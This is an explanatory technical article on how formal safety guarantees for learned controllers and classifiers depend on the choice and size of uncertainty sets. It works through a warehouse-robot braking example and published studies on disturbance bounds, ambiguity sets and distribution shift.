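# Choosing the uncertainty assumptions behind formal safety guarantees for learned systems

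## What a formal safety guarantee assumes

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system will meet a stated requirement under every condition in a stated collection. Engineers want such proofs for learned systems, meaning robots, image classifiers, forecasters and other systems whose behaviour comes at least partly from data. Unlike tests, which only show what happened in the cases somebody tried, a proof can cover infinitely many cases, including ones nobody thought of, as long as they are in the collection.

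That collection is the *assumed set*. Someone has to choose it before the proof can begin, and the choice can be much harder to defend than the proof. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) wrote in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* that the basic limitation of all model-based safety analysis is that every guarantee depends on the model being valid.

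### A robot that has to stop

Suppose a warehouse robot is moving at 2 m/s towards a shelf. Its brakes are rated to slow it at 4 m/s², but worn pads, a damp floor or a heavy load reduce the actual deceleration by an unknown amount w. A body moving at speed v with steady deceleration a stops in v²/(2a) metres, so this robot needs 2/(4 − w) metres. Its designer believes that w never exceeds 1, so sets the controller to brake when the shelf is two-thirds of a metre away.

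| Shortfall w (m/s²) | Actual deceleration (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) | Result when braking starts 0.67 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.50 | Stops 0.17 m short of the shelf |
| 1 | 3 | 0.67 | Stops with no room to spare |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | Hits the shelf at about 1.2 m/s |
| 3 | 1 | 2.00 | Hits the shelf at about 1.6 m/s |

The designer's guarantee contains an assumed set, a safety property and a proof, and each can be right or wrong independently of the others. The assumed set is all shortfalls w from 0 to 1. The safety property is that the robot never runs into the shelf. The proof is that stopping distance grows with w, so the worst case is w = 1, where the robot stops in exactly two-thirds of a metre.

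At w = 2 the robot crashes, but the proof is still correct because it did not cover that shortfall. In this example, every shortfall above 1 causes a collision because the controller leaves no slack. In general, a safety proof does not show whether the system will fail under conditions outside the assumed set.

The value w = 0 is the *nominal model*, the best single estimate of how the system behaves. The *radius* is how far the assumed set extends from that estimate, here 1 m/s². The nominal model is usually at the centre of the set, but in the braking example it is at one end because the brakes can only fall short. With a radius of zero, the guarantee would cover only a robot with perfect brakes.

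The meaning of "nominal" varies slightly. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) use it for the part of a model that holds prior knowledge, such as the laws of physics. They add a part learned from data, and the sum is their best estimate. For worst-case analysis, they combine the remaining model error and any outside forces into one disturbance term, which they assume is bounded.

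### Two forms of guarantee

The braking guarantee has the form "for every disturbance in the set, the system stays safe". The other common form is "for every probability distribution in the set, the expected loss is at most a stated bound", where loss measures how badly things went.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the optimization problems behind two kinds of guarantee. In robust optimization, which they trace to work by Soyster in 1973, the decision-maker picks the option that does best under the worst parameter value in a set. This needs no probabilities, but it treats every value in the set alike and considers only the worst, so the decision can be too cautious to use. Distributionally robust optimization uses probabilities without assuming they are known exactly. The decision-maker picks the option with the lowest expected loss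 under the worst distribution in a set. Since Keynes and Knight wrote in 1921, economists have distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from ambiguity, where they are at least partly unknown.

Suppose maintenance records show that 10% of the robot's stops are on a wet floor, where w = 2, and the rest are on a dry one, where w = 0. The expected stopping distance is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.55 m. If the designer trusts the records only enough to assume that at most 30% of stops are wet, the worst distribution in the set gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.65 m, so the expected stopping distance is at most 0.65 m for every distribution in the set. But each wet stop takes 1 m, so a robot with only 0.65 m to stop would hit the shelf on every wet stop. A bound on an average suits losses that add up over time, such as forecasting errors, but it is a poor substitute for a worst-case guarantee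 when even one failure is unacceptable.

A worst-case guarantee can also become probabilistic when engineers estimate the set of possible disturbances from data. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) gives both versions for a robot arm. If the designer knows beforehand how fast the disturbance can change, the safety guarantee is absolute. If the designer instead estimates that limit by conformal prediction, a method that sizes sets from past errors, safety holds with probability at least 1 − α, where α is an error rate chosen in advance. This weaker guarantee no longer assumes a known limit, but it does assume that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order.

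Most research on safe controllers assumes that disturbances are bounded and that the bounds are known, which *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) calls uncommon in practice. Some disturbances have no bound. For example, the errors of a Kalman filter, a standard way to estimate a robot's position from noisy sensors, can in principle be any size. Any bounded set therefore leaves out some possible errors, so a guarantee that covers them has to be probabilistic.

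### Four kinds of assumed set

**Disturbance sets** contain the values that unmodelled forces, noise or model errors may take at each moment. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) assumes such a set for its robot controller. At each step, the robot's next state depends on its present state, the control input and a disturbance from a bounded set. The designer also specifies a failure set, the states that the robot must never enter. A starting state counts as safe if some control policy can keep the robot out of the failure set for all time, whatever disturbances from the bounded set arrive, even if they can react to each control input. In simulation, a learned version of this method kept a four-legged robot safe in all 50 trials against disturbances trained to make it fail, while the unprotected robot stayed safe in 16% of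 trials. This is good evidence about disturbances of the assumed size, but not about larger ones.

Oh and colleagues note that the disturbance set and the modelling assumptions together specify an *operational design domain*, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work safely. For the warehouse robot, these might be "dry concrete, loads up to 50 kg, speeds up to 2 m/s". The proof, however, assumes that the shortfall w is at most 1. A theorem about braking cannot establish that dry concrete and a 50 kg load keep w within that limit, so somebody has to measure these brakes on this floor.

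**Perturbation sets** hold the altered versions of one input on which a model's output must stay correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the usual definition for an image classifier: it is robust at a picture x, with radius ε, if every picture within distance ε of x gets the same label as x. One way to prove this uses the network's Lipschitz constant L, a cap on how fast its scores can change as the input changes. When ordinary Euclidean distance measures both inputs and scores, the label cannot change within a distance of

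(top score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L).

A lead of 0.5 with L = 1 therefore certifies a radius of about 0.35. The certificate for a given picture is good enough only if its certified radius is at least ε, the radius that the application requires.

This proof shows only that the label stays the same, which is weaker than showing that the label is right. If the classifier is confidently wrong about a picture, the certificate guarantees only that it gives the same wrong label throughout the neighbourhood. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme example of a classifier that assigns every input the same label, which is certified everywhere but worthless. They also point out that a picture an attacker has already altered can be certified. To count as correct over the whole perturbation set, a prediction must be certified and right at the original picture,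 and the altered pictures must have the same true class as the original.

An **ambiguity set** contains the probability distributions that might govern the uncertain quantities. Al Taha and Bitar (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Risk-Sensitive Estimation via Conditional Value-at-Risk*, built one for a model that forecasts the next day's 24 hourly electricity prices in PJM, an American market. Their nominal distribution gives equal weight to each day of training data from May and June 2013. The ambiguity set contains every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance, or radius, of the nominal one. Wasserstein distance measures how much probability mass one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. A larger radius reflects less trust in the training data, and a radius of zero leaves only the nominal distribution. They bounded the average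 of the worst 1% of squared errors rather than the expected loss, because rare price spikes do the most damage.

The model was tested on July 2013, chosen because its spikes exceeded any in the training data. As the radius grew from zero, the worst July errors at first shrank. A nominal model built from past data contains only spikes that have already happened, so in this case allowing some distance from it helped.

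**Function class bounds** limit how rough or large an unknown function may be. They matter when a system must draw conclusions about settings it has not tried. Suppose the warehouse robot shows a shortfall of 0.5 with a 10 kg load, and its designer assumes that each further kilogram adds at most 0.1. Then the shortfall at 15 kg is at most 1.0, and the designer can prove the robot safe at a load nobody has tested, provided the 0.1 bound is correct.

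SafeOpt and its relatives, a family of algorithms that tune a controller by trying settings on the real machine, work similarly. They use the measurements so far to compute a lower limit on how safe each untried setting is, and try only those whose lower limit is acceptable. They measure roughness more abstractly, with a norm (a kind of size) in a space of functions. The safety of the tuning depends on a bound on this norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that engineers cannot at present derive such a bound from what they typically know about a machine, so they have no justification for the one they use.

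### Sets that are too small or too large

If the assumed set is too small, real conditions fall outside it and the guarantee does not apply to them. Fisac and colleagues deliberately produced this failure with a small quadrotor that was learning to follow a vertical path close to the floor. The proof behind its safety controller allowed for unmodelled accelerations of up to 2 m/s² in either direction, which was generous for the errors of their simple flight model in still air. About 45 seconds into the flight, they switched on a fan aimed at the vehicle from the side and tilted slightly upwards. The vehicle used some of its control effort to steady itself against the airflow, and this disturbed its vertical motion in a way that the model left out. It struck the ground repeatedly.

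Making every set very large can prevent a system from doing its task. Performance given up to guard against conditions that do not occur is called *conservatism*, and too much of it makes the task impossible. For the warehouse robot, a radius of 3 means keeping 2 m clear ahead when travelling at 2 m/s. In an aisle with only 1.5 m of clear space, the robot would have to slow to about 1.7 m/s. A radius of 3.9 yields the certificate "stops within 20 metres", which is true but useless in a 15-metre room. At a radius of 4, the set includes brakes that do nothing, so no stopping distance can be guaranteed at any speed.

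A computer search for a controller can run into the same limit. In *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning*, Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares (2026) looked for controllers that provably keep a system inside a prescribed region. Their proof requires a safety margin at each boundary of the region, and for any given controller that margin grows in proportion to the assumed disturbance bound. The bound counts twice because disturbances affect both the system in operation and the data from which the controller was learned. If the margin is too large for the region, the method returns no controller. The proof's conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so a safe controller might still exist, but the designer has no certificate for one.

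According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), an invalid norm bound in controller tuning can easily lead to safety violations, while a very cautious one can leave the algorithm with no new setting that it may try. When a design problem has no solution, designers sometimes keep the uncertainty set and weaken the safety property. Schoellig and colleagues describe the standard way to do this, a "soft" constraint that permits temporary violations but penalizes them. The problem then has a solution, but the guarantee is weaker than the one the designer first asked for.

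The proof assumes the uncertainty set, so it can't be used to choose the set's radius. For any radius r with 0 ≤ r < 4, the same one-line argument shows that if w is at most r, a robot that brakes 2/(4 − r) metres away will stop in time. These theorems are all true, so choosing among them requires facts about floors and brakes, and a judgement about how much aisle space to give up to avoid a collision.

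Fisac and colleagues met the same problem in another flight, where the vehicle revised its disturbance bound as it flew. The initial bound was 1.5 m/s² everywhere. After ten seconds of data, the vehicle computed a new bound and used it to compute a new safe region, which turned out to be too permissive. A third bound, based on twenty seconds of data, gave a region between the first two. The safety computation produced a region from each of the three bounds. The problem with the second bound was revealed during the flight, when the vehicle kept measuring disturbances close to the edge of what that bound allowed.

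## Which changes the assumed set allows

Specifying an assumed set means choosing the directions in which it extends as well as its radius. This choice wasn't apparent in the braking example because the shortfall w is a single number that can only go up. Distributions and pictures can change in many more ways. Every rule for measuring distance treats some of those changes as small, others as large and others as impossible, which determines the set's shape.

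Suppose the warehouse robot's log holds 30 stops. The floor was dry and w was 0 in 27 of them, and the floor was wet and w was 2 in the other three. The designer plans to start braking 1 m from the shelf, which is exactly enough at w = 2, and wants to know how often the robot could still hit it. Based on the log alone, the robot would never hit the shelf.

### Three shapes for an ambiguity set

**Moment sets** contain every distribution with certain stated averages, often a mean and a variance. The logged shortfalls have mean 0.2 and variance 0.36. A different log, with 26 stops at w = 0, three at w = 1 and one at w = 3, has the same mean and variance. The robot needs 2 m at w = 3, so one stop in 30 now ends in a collision, though the mean and variance are unchanged.

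Kuhn and colleagues trace this kind of set to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when a seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. They also show that very different distributions can share the same mean and variance. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of a value at least k standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/k². One distribution reaches that limit, with probability 1/(2k²) at each of the two points k standard deviations from the mean and the rest at the mean. For k = 3 the limit is 11%, while a normal distribution puts only 0.27% that far out. Someone who assumes only a mean and a variance must plan for the 11%, even if thousands of past observations make it implausible.

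**φ-divergence balls** compare probabilities by their ratios. If the nominal distribution gives outcome i probability qᵢ and another distribution gives it pᵢ, the divergence between them is

Σ qᵢ φ(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Choosing φ(t) = t ln t gives relative entropy, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). This is infinite whenever pᵢ is positive and qᵢ is zero, so a relative-entropy ball around the robot's log can change the proportions of w = 0 and w = 2 but cannot add any other shortfall. At a radius of ln 10, about 2.3, the ball includes the case where every stop is wet. Nothing is left to add after that, however large the radius.

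*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) describes this restriction to observed outcomes as a property of φ-divergences in general. It holds for the usual ones but not for total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences |pᵢ − qᵢ|. Moving one stop in 30 to an unseen shortfall gives a total variation of 1/30 whether the new value is 2.1 or 3.9, because total variation doesn't depend on how far an outcome moves.

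**Wasserstein balls** take into account how far probability moves between outcomes. The robot's log becomes the alternative log when one dry stop moves from 0 to 1, two wet stops move from 2 to 1, and one wet stop moves from 2 to 3. Four moves of 1 m/s² among 30 stops give a distance of 4/30, or about 0.13, so a ball with that radius contains the alternative log, including its unseen shortfalls. Similarly, the Wasserstein set that Al Taha and Bitar put around past electricity prices could include spikes larger than any on record, whereas a relative-entropy ball around the same data could only make the recorded spikes more frequent.

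| Assumed set around the robot's log | What it contains | Worst share of stops that hit the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| The log alone | 27 stops at w = 0, three at w = 2 | 0 |
| Moment set | Any distribution with mean 0.2 and variance 0.36 | Just under 10% |
| Relative-entropy ball, any radius | New proportions of w = 0 and w = 2 | 0 |
| Wasserstein ball, radius 0.13 | Any distribution that costs at most 0.13 to reach | Just under 17% |

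The moment set and the Wasserstein ball both include distributions that give some probability to values of w just below 4, where the stopping distance grows without limit. Neither gives a finite bound on the expected stopping distance unless the designer also assumes that w cannot exceed some value, such as 3. If this is the only assumption, the set contains every distribution on the permitted outcomes, and the problem reduces to ordinary robust optimization against the worst single outcome, as Kuhn and colleagues point out.

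### Whether a larger radius can repair the shape

A designer who doubts the shape of a set can enlarge it to try to include the real change. This works only if that change is at a finite distance under the chosen distance measure, and if the certificate is still useful for a set large enough to contain it.

The relative-entropy ball fails the first condition. It certifies zero collisions at every radius, but one floor slightly slicker than those in the log is enough to make that guarantee false.

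The Wasserstein ball meets the first condition here but may not meet the second. The radius of 0.13 that includes one stop in 30 at w = 3 also includes brakes that fail completely on nearly 7% of stops. A mechanic might find the first case credible and the second absurd, but a larger radius includes both, and a smaller one can exclude the credible case. Changing the set's shape by capping w at 3 would exclude the absurd case and keep the credible one.

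*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) splits the trade-off into two terms. The first, sensitivity to shift, is a constant times the Wasserstein distance from the distribution met in use to the nearest member of the ambiguity set. The second is a penalty for guarding against the whole set. If the distribution met in use matches the alternative log, a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.13 reduces the sensitivity term to zero. With a relative-entropy ball, the distance stays at 0.13 at every radius, because no reweighting of the old log is closer to the alternative log than the old log itself. A larger relative-entropy ball would therefore add caution without protecting against this shift.

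### Shifts in the inputs and shifts in the outcome

A model that predicts an outcome Y from inputs X can face two kinds of distribution shift. In an X-shift, the mix of inputs changes, as when the warehouse has more wet days. In a Y|X-shift (read "Y given X"), the same inputs lead to different outcomes, as when a wet floor gives w = 3 after the concrete is polished. An ambiguity set that lets only the distribution of inputs vary excludes the shift caused by polishing, however large its radius.

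Both kinds of shift can occur together. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an American online retailer that used 368 features to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. The training data covered customers who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012, the company launched a "buy one, get two free" offer, though it had never before discounted by more than 20%. The customers it attracted differed from the earlier ones, and large discounts sent by email, previously associated with customers leaving, became associated with customers staying. A neural network's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random leaver above a random stayer, fell by about 7%, from 0.729 to 0.676. The comparison does not show how much of the fall came from each kind of shift.

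Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tried to separate them. They used five tabular datasets, drawn from the US census and from traffic records, and trained models on one place or year to predict, for example, whether a person earns at least $50,000. They then tested the models elsewhere. To split each loss of accuracy, they reweighted both datasets towards inputs that occur in both, using the density

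s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the input densities in the two places. On these shared inputs the mix of X is the same, so any remaining difference in a model's error has to come from Y|X. They attribute the rest of the loss to the inputs.

Liu and colleagues found that Y|X-shift, a change in how labels depend on inputs, explained over half the fall in accuracy in 87.2% of the 169 pairs of places or years where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points (their introduction gives 80%). Sets that let only the inputs vary are therefore poorly suited to this kind of shift, at least for data like these. The researchers expect such shifts to be less common in image recognition, where people assign labels by looking at the input.

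Whether a change counts as a Y|X-shift also depends on which variables the dataset includes. A model trained on Californians lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, and 89% of that loss was due to Y|X-shift. The relation between inputs and outcome had changed most for college-educated people in fields such as management and education, which suggested that language mattered. Adding each person's English proficiency to the inputs reduced the loss to 2.1 points. Adding it made no significant difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota.

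Robust training helped much less. The study compared five DRO methods, some based on φ-divergences, with ordinary models over 86,000 configurations in all. The DRO methods were competitive in three of seven settings and behind in the other four. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the methods perturb the training distribution within a set fixed in advance, without information about the place where the model will be used. When they tuned the methods on a small sample from that place, accuracy improved notably.

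The 2023 comparison was confounded because all the DRO methods used neural networks, while many of the other methods used ensembles of decision trees, which tend to do well on tabular data. An August 2025 version expanded the study to 8 datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Liu and colleagues again found robust methods no better than ordinary ones, and the type of model and its tuning mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

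Namkoong, one of the team, reported in a 2024 talk, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, that the worst-case distributions the methods guarded against did not match real states. When the team trained tree models for a public health insurance task on the worst case found by a relative-entropy method, the worst result across 50 states improved, but overall accuracy across the states dropped a lot. Restricting the shift to a few variables did not solve the problem, because performance varied widely with the variables chosen.

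*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, which covers 15 classification tasks in fields including health care and finance, reports somewhat more favorable results for robust methods. These methods narrowed the gap in accuracy between familiar and shifted data, but also lowered accuracy on the familiar data.

The results count against choosing an ambiguity set for mathematical convenience, which Namkoong describes as the usual practice, and then expecting it to contain the shifts that actually happen. They do not refute a DRO theorem, because the researchers measured accuracy and did not check whether the loss in Puerto Rico exceeded a certified bound or whether Puerto Rico's distribution was in the ambiguity set.

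### Norm balls around pictures

The usual perturbation set for an image classifier is a *norm ball*, which contains every image within a fixed distance of the original. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the colour values. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, each between 0 and 1. Brightening all of them by 0.01 moves the picture by 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9.

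The certificate worked out earlier from a lead of 0.5 had a radius of about 0.35. A change that few people would notice is eleven times that size, so the certificate does not cover it. It covers uniform brightening only up to 0.0009, less than a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

Enlarging the ball to include a brightening of 0.05 requires a radius of 19.4, which also allows an 11-by-11 block of pixels to change from black to white. On a distant speed sign, that might be enough to turn a 3 into an 8. The correct label would then change inside the ball, so a classifier that gave the correct label throughout could not have the certificate.

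Small movements can produce even larger distances. Suppose a picture of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, is moved sideways by one pixel. It looks almost the same, but every value has changed from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The distance is 388, the largest possible between two pictures of this size, so a ball around the original that includes the shifted picture includes every other picture too. Only a classifier that gives all pictures the same label could be certified on that ball. Measuring distance by the largest change in any single value makes brightness easy to handle, since a uniform brightening of 0.05 then has distance 0.05, but the shifted stripes are still at the maximum distance.

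If the designer knows which change to expect, a set containing only that change works much better. Suppose brightness may vary by up to 0.05 in either direction. Each certificate of radius 0.35 covers a band of brightness about 0.0018 wide, so 56 evenly spaced versions of the picture cover the whole range. If all 56 get the same label with a certified radius of at least 0.35, the label holds at every brightness in the range. The proof uses only small norm balls, so it doesn't have to cover images in which a speed sign has been repainted.

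Fog and dirt on a lens have no such simple formula. A designer could instead learn the set from pairs of pictures of the same scene in different conditions. A generative model would learn to turn an original picture and a short code into an altered picture, and the perturbation set would be everything the model produces from codes within a chosen radius. Nearby codes should give similar fog, even if the pixels differ a lot. But the guarantee covers only fog that the model can produce, which may not include real fog.

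### Ambiguity sets from generative models

The same idea applies to whole distributions. Wen and Yang start with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into samples that resemble its training data. Their ambiguity set contains the distributions the model can generate with parameters that keep its reconstruction loss on the original data below a limit ε. Training alternates between adjusting the diffusion model to make the predictor's loss as high as the limit allows and training the predictor on the diffusion model's samples.

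The limit on reconstruction loss controls relative entropy in the reverse direction, Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ). This quantity is infinite when a distribution rules out something the data contain but finite when it adds something new, so the set can include distributions with outcomes absent from the data. For the robot, giving probability 1/30 to w = 3 and scaling down the rest produces a reverse relative entropy of ln(30/29), or about 0.03. The value would be the same for w = 3.9, so the method relies on the generator's learned knowledge to keep new outcomes realistic.

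Wen and Yang tested the method on forecasts of emissions from electricity generation. They trained on Californian data from 2023 and 2024 and tested on 14 combinations of region and year, from California, Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. Their method's mean squared error averaged 0.0163, against 0.0450 for ordinary training, 0.0288 for a relative-entropy method and 0.0342 for a Wasserstein method. The Wasserstein method's set allows unseen outcomes, but the method beat the relative-entropy one in only two of the 14 tests. Allowing unseen outcomes was evidently not enough to make it the more accurate of the two, though it also used an approximation that, according to Wen and Yang, tends to be too conservative.

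The generative set is a weaker basis for a guarantee than these scores suggest. A certificate has to bound the loss from above for every member of the set, but a search for the worst member finds a loss that some member reaches, and another member might have a higher loss. Wen and Yang prove that this gap shrinks as the search runs longer, but they do not give a probability that the set contains the distribution encountered in use. The limit ε is also hard to interpret, because their bound on relative entropy adds terms that depend on the generator's design and on the unknown nominal distribution.

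If every distribution that might occur lies within Wasserstein distance Γ of one the generator can produce, the generator's limitations add at most Γ times a constant to the error in finding the worst case. The constant measures how fast the loss changes with the data. A more capable generator makes Γ smaller, but the designer can't know Γ without knowing which distributions might occur, which is what the ambiguity set was supposed to specify.

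## Sizing the set to contain the true distribution

The shape of an ambiguity set does not determine its radius. The simplest way to choose the radius, according to Kuhn and colleagues, is to make the set large enough to contain the distribution that generated the data with high probability. That probability is called the set's *coverage*.

### The coverage argument

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) picks the decision x that solves

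min over x of [ max over P in 𝒫 of E_P ℓ(x, Z) ],

where Z is the uncertain quantity, ℓ(x, Z) is the loss, 𝒫 is the ambiguity set and E_P is the average under the distribution P. For the warehouse robot, Z is the braking shortfall w, x could be a speed limit, and the loss could be the stopping distance. The inner maximum is the certificate for decision x. The argument that this certificate is valid has three premises:

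1. With probability at least 1 − η, the set contains the distribution that produced the data.
2. The computed worst case is at least as high as the expected loss under every distribution in the set.
3. Future conditions follow the same distribution as the data.

With probability at least 1 − η, the true expected loss is therefore no higher than the computed worst case. The maximum over a set can't be lower than the value at one of its members, so Kuhn and colleagues state this as a theorem without proof. The probability is over the draw of the data. If many designers each collect an independent log and use η = 5%, we can expect at least 95% of them to get a valid bound, but none can tell from the log whether theirs is valid.

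The argument also holds when a designer uses the same data both to build the set and to choose the decision. Suppose she compares 20 speed limits on the same 30 stops and picks the one with the lowest average loss. Part of that low average is probably luck, so the robot will tend to do worse in use. But if the set contains the true distribution, the certificates for all 20 speed limits hold, including the one for the limit she picked.

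Building a separate uncertainty set for each decision does not guarantee 1 − δ coverage for the decision the optimizer selects. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) points out that each set may contain the true distribution with probability 1 − δ while the probability that all of them do is lower. The optimizer may then select a decision whose set does not contain the true distribution.

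### Wasserstein radii and the number of dimensions

How large must a Wasserstein ball be to satisfy the first premise? Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, took their answer from a theorem that Fournier and Guillin (2013) proved in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*. For N independent samples of a quantity with d dimensions, the radius is

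r = ( ln(c₁/η) / (c₂N) )^min(1/d, 1/2),

provided that N is large enough to make the expression in brackets at most 1. The case d = 2 needs a slightly more complicated formula. The constants c₁ and c₂ do not depend on N or η.

The exponent reflects both error in the sampled frequencies and the empty space between samples. If a fair coin decides between two outcomes, the share of heads in N tosses is typically wrong by an amount proportional to 1/√N, and correcting it means moving that much probability from one outcome to the other. To account for the empty space, Fournier and Guillin divide a d-dimensional cube into about N small cells, each with a side proportional to N^(−1/d). The probability that half of these cells contain no sample stays above some positive number however large N is. When that happens, a fixed share of the true probability lies at least about a cell's width from the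 nearest sample. Frequency error dominates in one dimension, where the gaps are small, while the gaps dominate above two dimensions.

Halving the radius therefore takes four times as much data in one dimension and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much in ten. For 24 hourly electricity prices, like those that Al Taha and Bitar forecast, it would take nearly 17 million times as much. The cube example shows that no better proof can remove this growth for distributions in general, but it can be avoided for special ones. Prices in neighbouring hours tend to move together, and if the data lie close to a lower-dimensional surface, the dimension of that surface can determine the rate. Kuhn and colleagues also describe results for linear prediction models, where only one combination of the variables matters and the one-dimensional rate applies.

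Higher confidence is much easier to get, because η appears only inside a logarithm. In ten dimensions, going from 95% to 99.5% coverage raises the radius by at most 6%. This helps when data come from several sources, as in federated learning, where organisations or devices train one model without pooling their data. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data* (2026) applies the coverage argument to this setting and gives each source its own ambiguity set. If each of ten sets has 95% coverage, the chance that all ten contain their own source's true distribution could be as low as 50%. Raising each set's coverage to 99.5% is enough to restore 95% overall. If the sources are similar enough, one accurate local set may contain all ten true distributions, which gives a tighter bound.

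### What the formula needs to know

The formula for the radius assumes that the samples are independent. It gives the same radius for 30 stops logged on three wet mornings as for 30 stops logged on separate days, even though the first log provides less information about the floor. Fournier and Guillin extend their bounds on the average distance to some kinds of dependent data, such as certain Markov chains, in which each state depends on the one before. They leave the corresponding probability bounds, which a coverage guarantee requires, to later work.

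Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also assume a *light tail*, meaning that the average of exp(|Z|^a) is finite for some exponent a > 1. Bounded quantities and normal distributions satisfy this condition, but an exponential distribution, a common model for the time between breakdowns, does not. Fournier and Guillin also cover many heavier tails, but for these tails, their bound on the probability that a ball of a given radius does not contain the true distribution falls more slowly as N grows. For an exponential distribution, the bound still falls faster than any power of N. If the designer can assume only that the average of |Z|^q is finite for some q above 2, the bound falls only as a power of N.

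No finite sample can show that a distribution has a light tail. A heavy-tailed distribution can put a small probability, proportional to 1/N, on values so far out that N samples have a fair chance of including nothing near them. Those missing values can still add substantially to the Wasserstein distance between the empirical and true distributions, because that distance depends on how far probability must move as well as how much.

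The constants raise the same difficulty. They depend on the exponent a and on the average of exp(|Z|^a) under the true distribution, so the designer needs a limit on a property of the distribution she is trying to learn about. If she assumes that the data are bounded, she can use the explicit values in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022). For ten-dimensional data inside a ball of diameter 1, the average distance between the empirical and true distributions is at most 5.73/N^(1/10). Any two distributions inside that ball are at most 1 apart, so this bound adds no information until N passes about 38 million.

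Sizing the set is much easier for the robot because its shortfall w has only one dimension, where the Wasserstein distance is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. Suppose the designer is sure that w never exceeds 3. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the curve drawn from N independent samples lies everywhere within √(ln(2/η)/(2N)) of the true one, with probability at least 1 − η. For 30 stops and η = 5%, this bound is 0.248. Multiplying it by 3, the width of the range, gives a radius of 0.74 m/s². This method would need more than 900 stops to justify the radius of 0.13 used earlier for the same log.

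Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider their radius too conservative for practical use. The constants make the ball larger than coverage requires, the formula depends on the data only through the sample size, and the certificate can hold even when the ball does not contain the true distribution. They recommend tuning the radius on the data instead, which can give a radius smaller than coverage requires.

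### Relative-entropy radii for categories

A relative-entropy ball around the logged data cannot contain the true distribution if that distribution is continuous, whatever the ball's radius. As Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn explain, every distribution in the ball gives positive probability to each exact value in the log, while a continuous distribution gives zero probability to any exact value. The method works for outcomes that fall into a fixed list of categories, such as dry, damp, wet, oily and icy floors.

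For categories, statisticians have a convenient large-sample result. Let qᵢ be the observed share of category i and pᵢ its true probability. As N grows, the distribution of 2N Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) approaches a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, where K is the number of categories. This *likelihood-ratio limit* gives the radius

r = χ²/(2N),

where χ² is the value that a chi-squared variable stays below with probability 1 − η. With five categories and 95% coverage, that value is 9.49, so 500 samples give a radius of 9.49/1000, or about 0.0095. If each category made up 20% of the sample, the true probability of any one of them could then be anywhere from about 15% to 26%.

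This is the reverse form of relative entropy that Wen and Yang's method controls, so the ball can include a category that is on the list but not in the log, though not a floor condition that nobody listed.

The formula does not include dimension explicitly, but K grows with the number of variables. Ten variables with three levels each make 59,049 categories, and a radius of 0.0095 would then require about three million samples, even if the large-sample limit were accurate with so many rare categories.

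With few samples, the large-sample limit can be inaccurate. *Confidence regions for the multinomial parameter with small sample size* (2008) criticises large-sample regions for poor and uncontrolled coverage, even with only two categories. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (Balsubramani, September 2026) measures the error by adding up the exact probabilities of every possible table of counts, for three to five equally likely categories and for three categories with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At ten samples with four or five categories, the set with the nominal 95% radius contained the true distribution 92% of the time. By 80 samples, coverage was within 1% of the target.

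These results are reassuring for common categories, but none of the categories tested had a probability below 10%. Suppose that 7% of the robot's stops are on an oily floor, and the designer sorts stops into oily and not oily. There is an 11% chance that a log of 30 stops includes no oily ones. The likelihood-ratio ball then allows at most 6.2% oily stops, which excludes the true 7%. Coverage is therefore at most 89%, and the failures come from the logs that make the floor look safest.

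Some radii are valid at every sample size, but they are much larger. *Optimal Confidence Regions for the Multinomial Parameter* (2020) lists two bounds that give 0.068 and 0.041, instead of 0.0095, for five categories and 500 samples. In Balsubramani's cases, the formula that gives 0.068 produced radii 2.5 to 5.5 times the smallest adequate radius, and its ball contained the true distribution at least 99.99% of the time. Calculating the radius exactly avoids this excess, but it requires the true probabilities, which Balsubramani could specify but a designer does not know.

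### Computing the worst case

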